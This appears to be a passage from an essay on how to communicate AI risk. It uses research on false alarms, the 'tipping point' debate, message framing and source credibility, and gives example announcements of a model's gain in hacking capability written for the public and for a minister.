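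LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect of false alarms in a game where students managed a road-maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. When the computer program advising the students followed this rule exactly, which was the best possible advice, it recommended salt on 45 nights, and the roads didn't freeze on 29 of them, a false alarm rate of 64%.

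Other groups got advice based on a higher or lower threshold, with false-alarm rates from 53% to 68%. Very high and very low rates led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate didn't significantly change how well students decided or how often they followed the advice. Showing them the chance of frost alongside the advice improved both. The expected cost of their decisions averaged $1,050 a night with the best advice alone and $991 when they also saw the probability. Perfect decisions would have cost $920, so adding the probability closed about 45% of the gap.

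The false-alarm rates in this game were fairly similar, so the game can't show what happens when 95% of warnings are false. The students also learned the outcome every night, whereas it may take years to find out whether a warning about AI was justified.

People who are given a probability without advice may fail to act on a low risk, even when acting is worthwhile. In a related version of the game, students who saw the chance of frost salted on 77% of the nights when it was worthwhile, compared with 70% for students who didn't see it. They also wasted less salt. But when the chance was 17–23%, just high enough to justify salting, they salted less often than students who saw no probability. They seem to have treated a one-in-five chance as too small to act on.

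Many warnings about AI concern fairly unlikely but very harmful events, so this mistake matters. A message should give the probability and the recommended action, such as "There is about a one-in-five chance of an attack this month, so install the update today." That sentence is still correct if no attack comes. A separate laboratory experiment found that recommending precautions without giving probabilities is more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect, and that combining the two keeps most of the benefits of each.

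### The dispute over "tipping points"

Climate scientists have argued for years about how to describe sudden change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines a *tipping point* as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Possible examples are the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents and the Amazon rainforest turning into grassland. Climate scientists adopted the term in the mid-2000s, partly to convey urgency. In 2008 Tim Lenton and colleagues warned that smooth projections might lull society into a false sense of security.

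Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the term "tipping point" covers processes with little in common. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible but not abrupt on a human timescale, while the loss of summer Arctic sea ice seems to be reversible. The word "point" also suggests more precision than scientists have. One review put the threshold for the Atlantic currents anywhere between 1.4 °C and 8 °C of warming. In some climate models, the currents collapse in one run but not in another with identical emissions, so there may be no single threshold.

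Kopp and colleagues also found that people confuse tipping points with the target of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Governments negotiated that target to limit harm, but news stories and scientific papers refer to "the 1.5 °C tipping point". If the world passes 1.5 °C and nothing dramatic happens, people may stop believing climate scientists.

A company may deliberately set a capability threshold for AI low, so a model could cross it without doing any harm. When a model crosses it, the announcement should explain that the threshold marks where preparations begin. Otherwise, people will expect a disaster and, when none comes, conclude that the experts were wrong.

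Lenton defended the term "tipping point" in an email to Grist, saying that tipping points are real and that the critique could mislead readers into thinking they aren't. Lenton also said from experience that the framing helps people understand the risks.

Experiments suggest that the phrase "tipping point" matters less than either its supporters or its critics believe. *Tipping points ahead?* (Formanski, Pein and colleagues, 2022) compared four groups, with 381 participants in total. One group read that the climate would change abruptly at certain thresholds and watched a curve on a graph steepen. Another read that it would change steadily and saw a straight line. The first group thought abrupt changes more likely (5.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale), but the two groups rated the overall risk of climate change almost identically, at 5.67 and 5.64. The abrupt version did not make people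 feel more helpless either. However, most participants were already worried, so there was little room for worry to grow.

Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, gave 851 Norwegians a longer text about either tipping points or climate change in general. The tipping-point text raised concern slightly more, by 0.14 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.27). Before reading, only 13% of participants could give a correct example or feature of a tipping point, so most people would have learned very little from the phrase alone.

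A vivid story can have mixed effects. Bellamy (2023) describes a study of 404 people who saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film in which the Atlantic currents shut down. They became more concerned about climate change but came to think abrupt changes were less likely and further off. The film may have made such changes seem like fiction, and a sensational headline about AI might do the same to a real gain in capability.

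If the choice of phrase hardly affects how concerned readers are, writers may as well choose the most accurate one. Kopp and colleagues recommend saying which property is meant, such as abruptness or irreversibility. Instead of "takeoff", writers on AI could likewise say that a score jumped once, or that it has started rising faster. Kopp and colleagues also suggest "potential surprises" for dangers whose probability nobody knows, which is accurate but probably too vague for a headline.

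### Which dangers to mention

A full article can change opinions about AI more than a phrase can. In May 2024, researchers ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans. Some read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, and others read only a definition. The article about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits raised support for development by 0.24 but did not reduce support for regulation.

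In an earlier experiment, people read a single positive or negative sentence, and support for AI stayed between 55% and 59% either way. The forecasts of sudden change that Menon and Zhang tested also had little effect. Specific examples in a longer text may explain the difference. But the researchers asked for opinions immediately after people read the article, and they excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on it, even though many ordinary readers would spend less time than that.

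*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about different dangers. The messages covered six themes, including jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which included human extinction. Each of 1,063 Americans saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk did worst overall and were among the bottom two themes for most demographic groups.

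Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they measured which messages people prefer, not whether reading one changes anyone's mind or behaviour. Something also has to rank last, even if every message is persuasive. With three messages per theme, a single bad one can lower the theme's average, as happened with mental health. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the worry to politics.

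The ranking is still reasonable evidence that concrete harms hold people's attention better. Writers can apply this by describing a concrete consequence of the result. For a gain in hacking skill, that might be a hospital losing access to its records. Writers would mislead readers if they turned the same result into a story about jobs because jobs poll well.

If the analysts think a catastrophe is possible, they should say so and give their odds, even though the subject is unpopular. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* warns that people reject facts when they suspect someone has filtered the information to manipulate them.

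### When the company gives the warning

People tend to believe a carmaker that admits its brakes are faulty, because the admission loses it customers. An AI company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is very good, so people have less reason to believe the warning.

A simple formula shows how much such a warning should change a listener's mind:

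odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

A company can be completely honest about a danger and still fail to convince people, because they think it might give the same warning if the danger weren't real. As an invented example, suppose a listener is 50% sure the danger is real, and thinks the company would give a warning 90% of the time if it were and 60% of the time if it weren't. The warning multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the listener should now be 60% sure. If an outside tester were just as likely to warn of a real danger but would give a false warning only 10% of the time, its warning alone should make the same listener 90% sure.

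Many people already distrust AI developers. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in five countries in which 42% said AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% said they did. No experiment seems to have given people the same warning about an AI system from its developer and from an independent body. The mock-article study suggests a similar test, with trusted and distrusted sources, for future work.

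A company can make its warning more credible by doing something costly. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, which is better evidence of sincerity than a press release. But a sincere company can still overestimate its own model, and a restriction also brings publicity.

The company can do more by giving outsiders access before the announcement and letting them publish whatever they find. Everyone else should say where each claim comes from, so readers can tell which ones someone outside the company has tested. "Anthropic says the model found thousands of flaws" and "the AI Security Institute watched it complete a simulated attack" are both useful sentences, but only the second describes an outside test.

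### One result, written three ways

Imagine that a public testing institute finds a new AI system, Model A, seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. These are the figures that Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview, and the other details are invented. A newspaper might print this headline:

> AI hacking power leaps seven months overnight, leaving banks defenceless

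The headline's number is correct, but almost everything around it is wrong. "Overnight" suggests that the model gained the skill in a day, but the seven months come from a comparison with a trend the headline omits. The headline also gives no range for the number, and nobody tested a bank.

A nervous institute might write this instead:

> Preliminary results suggest that Model A might be somewhat more capable than certain earlier systems in some security-related areas. Methods vary, and there is considerable uncertainty about the size of the difference.

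Nothing here is false, but readers don't learn how large the gain is or which doubts matter most, and they can't tell whether to do anything. Vagueness can also delay decisions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which students imagined deciding whether to book a holiday. Those who didn't know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book, and would pay a small sum to postpone the decision. Interested parties can exploit vagueness too, as the tobacco industry did when it argued that the health effects of smoking were uncertain.

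A better version gives the eight points in order:

> **AI model reaches new level of hacking skill about seven months early**
>
> We tested how well Model A, a new AI system, can break into practice computer networks. Such systems have been improving steadily, and we expected one to reach this level in November, but Model A reached it in April. We are 90% confident that it is between three and thirteen months early. The early gain may be a one-off, because the company spent unusually heavily on the model. Our practice networks had no human defenders, so we don't know whether Model A could break into a well-protected bank. For now, only organisations that repair software can use it. We recommend that everyone else install security updates promptly. We will publish tests on defended networks on 15 June, and will correct this estimate if necessary.

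Dates do much of the work here, because everyone knows how far April is from November. The uncertainty comes with a number, and each remaining doubt has a reason that readers can understand. (A statistician might object that a 90% confidence interval isn't quite the same as being 90% confident. For this audience the difference is too small to be worth a sentence.)

The institute should suggest a headline, because otherwise an editor will write one from whatever stands out. It also helps to warn journalists about the likely misreading, which in this case is that the model needs seven months to break into something. Giving them the name of an outside expert who has seen the results and is free to disagree helps too.

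### The version for a minister

In *Communicating scientific uncertainty* (2014), Baruch Fischhoff and Alex Davis argue that what people need to know depends on the decision they face. Someone in the path of a hurricane needs a clear signal to leave or stay. Officials who have to regulate a new technology need to understand it well enough to create options that don't exist yet. Most of the public need a signal about Model A, and it is to install their updates. A minister has more to decide:

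> Model A is very probably ahead of the trend in breaking into software. We estimate that it is seven months ahead (90% range: 3 to 13). If other companies stay on trend, their models will reach this level around November, but it could be as early as July. You could require hospitals and power companies to install urgent updates within two weeks. That would be expensive, but useful even if our estimate is wrong. You could also ask the company to give hospitals and power companies early access to the model, which would cost less but make theft of the model more likely. We need a decision by 1 May. We will have results for defended networks on 15 June.

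A cautious minister would plan for the low end of the range. If Model A is only three months ahead, other companies will catch up by July, and the government will have less time to prepare before the ability spreads. Thirteen months sounds more alarming to the public because it is the bigger leap.

The version for the public covers what people should do, while the version for the minister covers the options and their drawbacks. The European Food Safety Authority tells its scientists not to imply that they prefer one option, because weighing cost and feasibility is outside their remit. Advisers with a broader remit can reasonably recommend an option, as long as they keep the recommendation separate from the measurement.

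Ministers often want a plain answer on whether something is safe. EFSA points out that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, and that scientists can give a plain answer once someone has defined that level. If the government has already agreed a trigger, the institute can say whether Model A has reached it. Without an agreed trigger, the minister is asking the analysts to make a political decision.

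The technical doubts can go in an annex. Fischhoff and Davis propose a short standard summary that includes how much results vary, how well the researchers did the study, and how far its findings apply elsewhere. For a result like this one, the annex would give the range of results and note that developers count attempts differently and that practice networks are easier to attack than most real ones.

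The minister's version and the published version should contain the same figures, because the minister's may not stay private. The Gaither report reached the *Washington Post* within weeks. If a secret estimate were more frightening than the published one and became known, people would doubt both.
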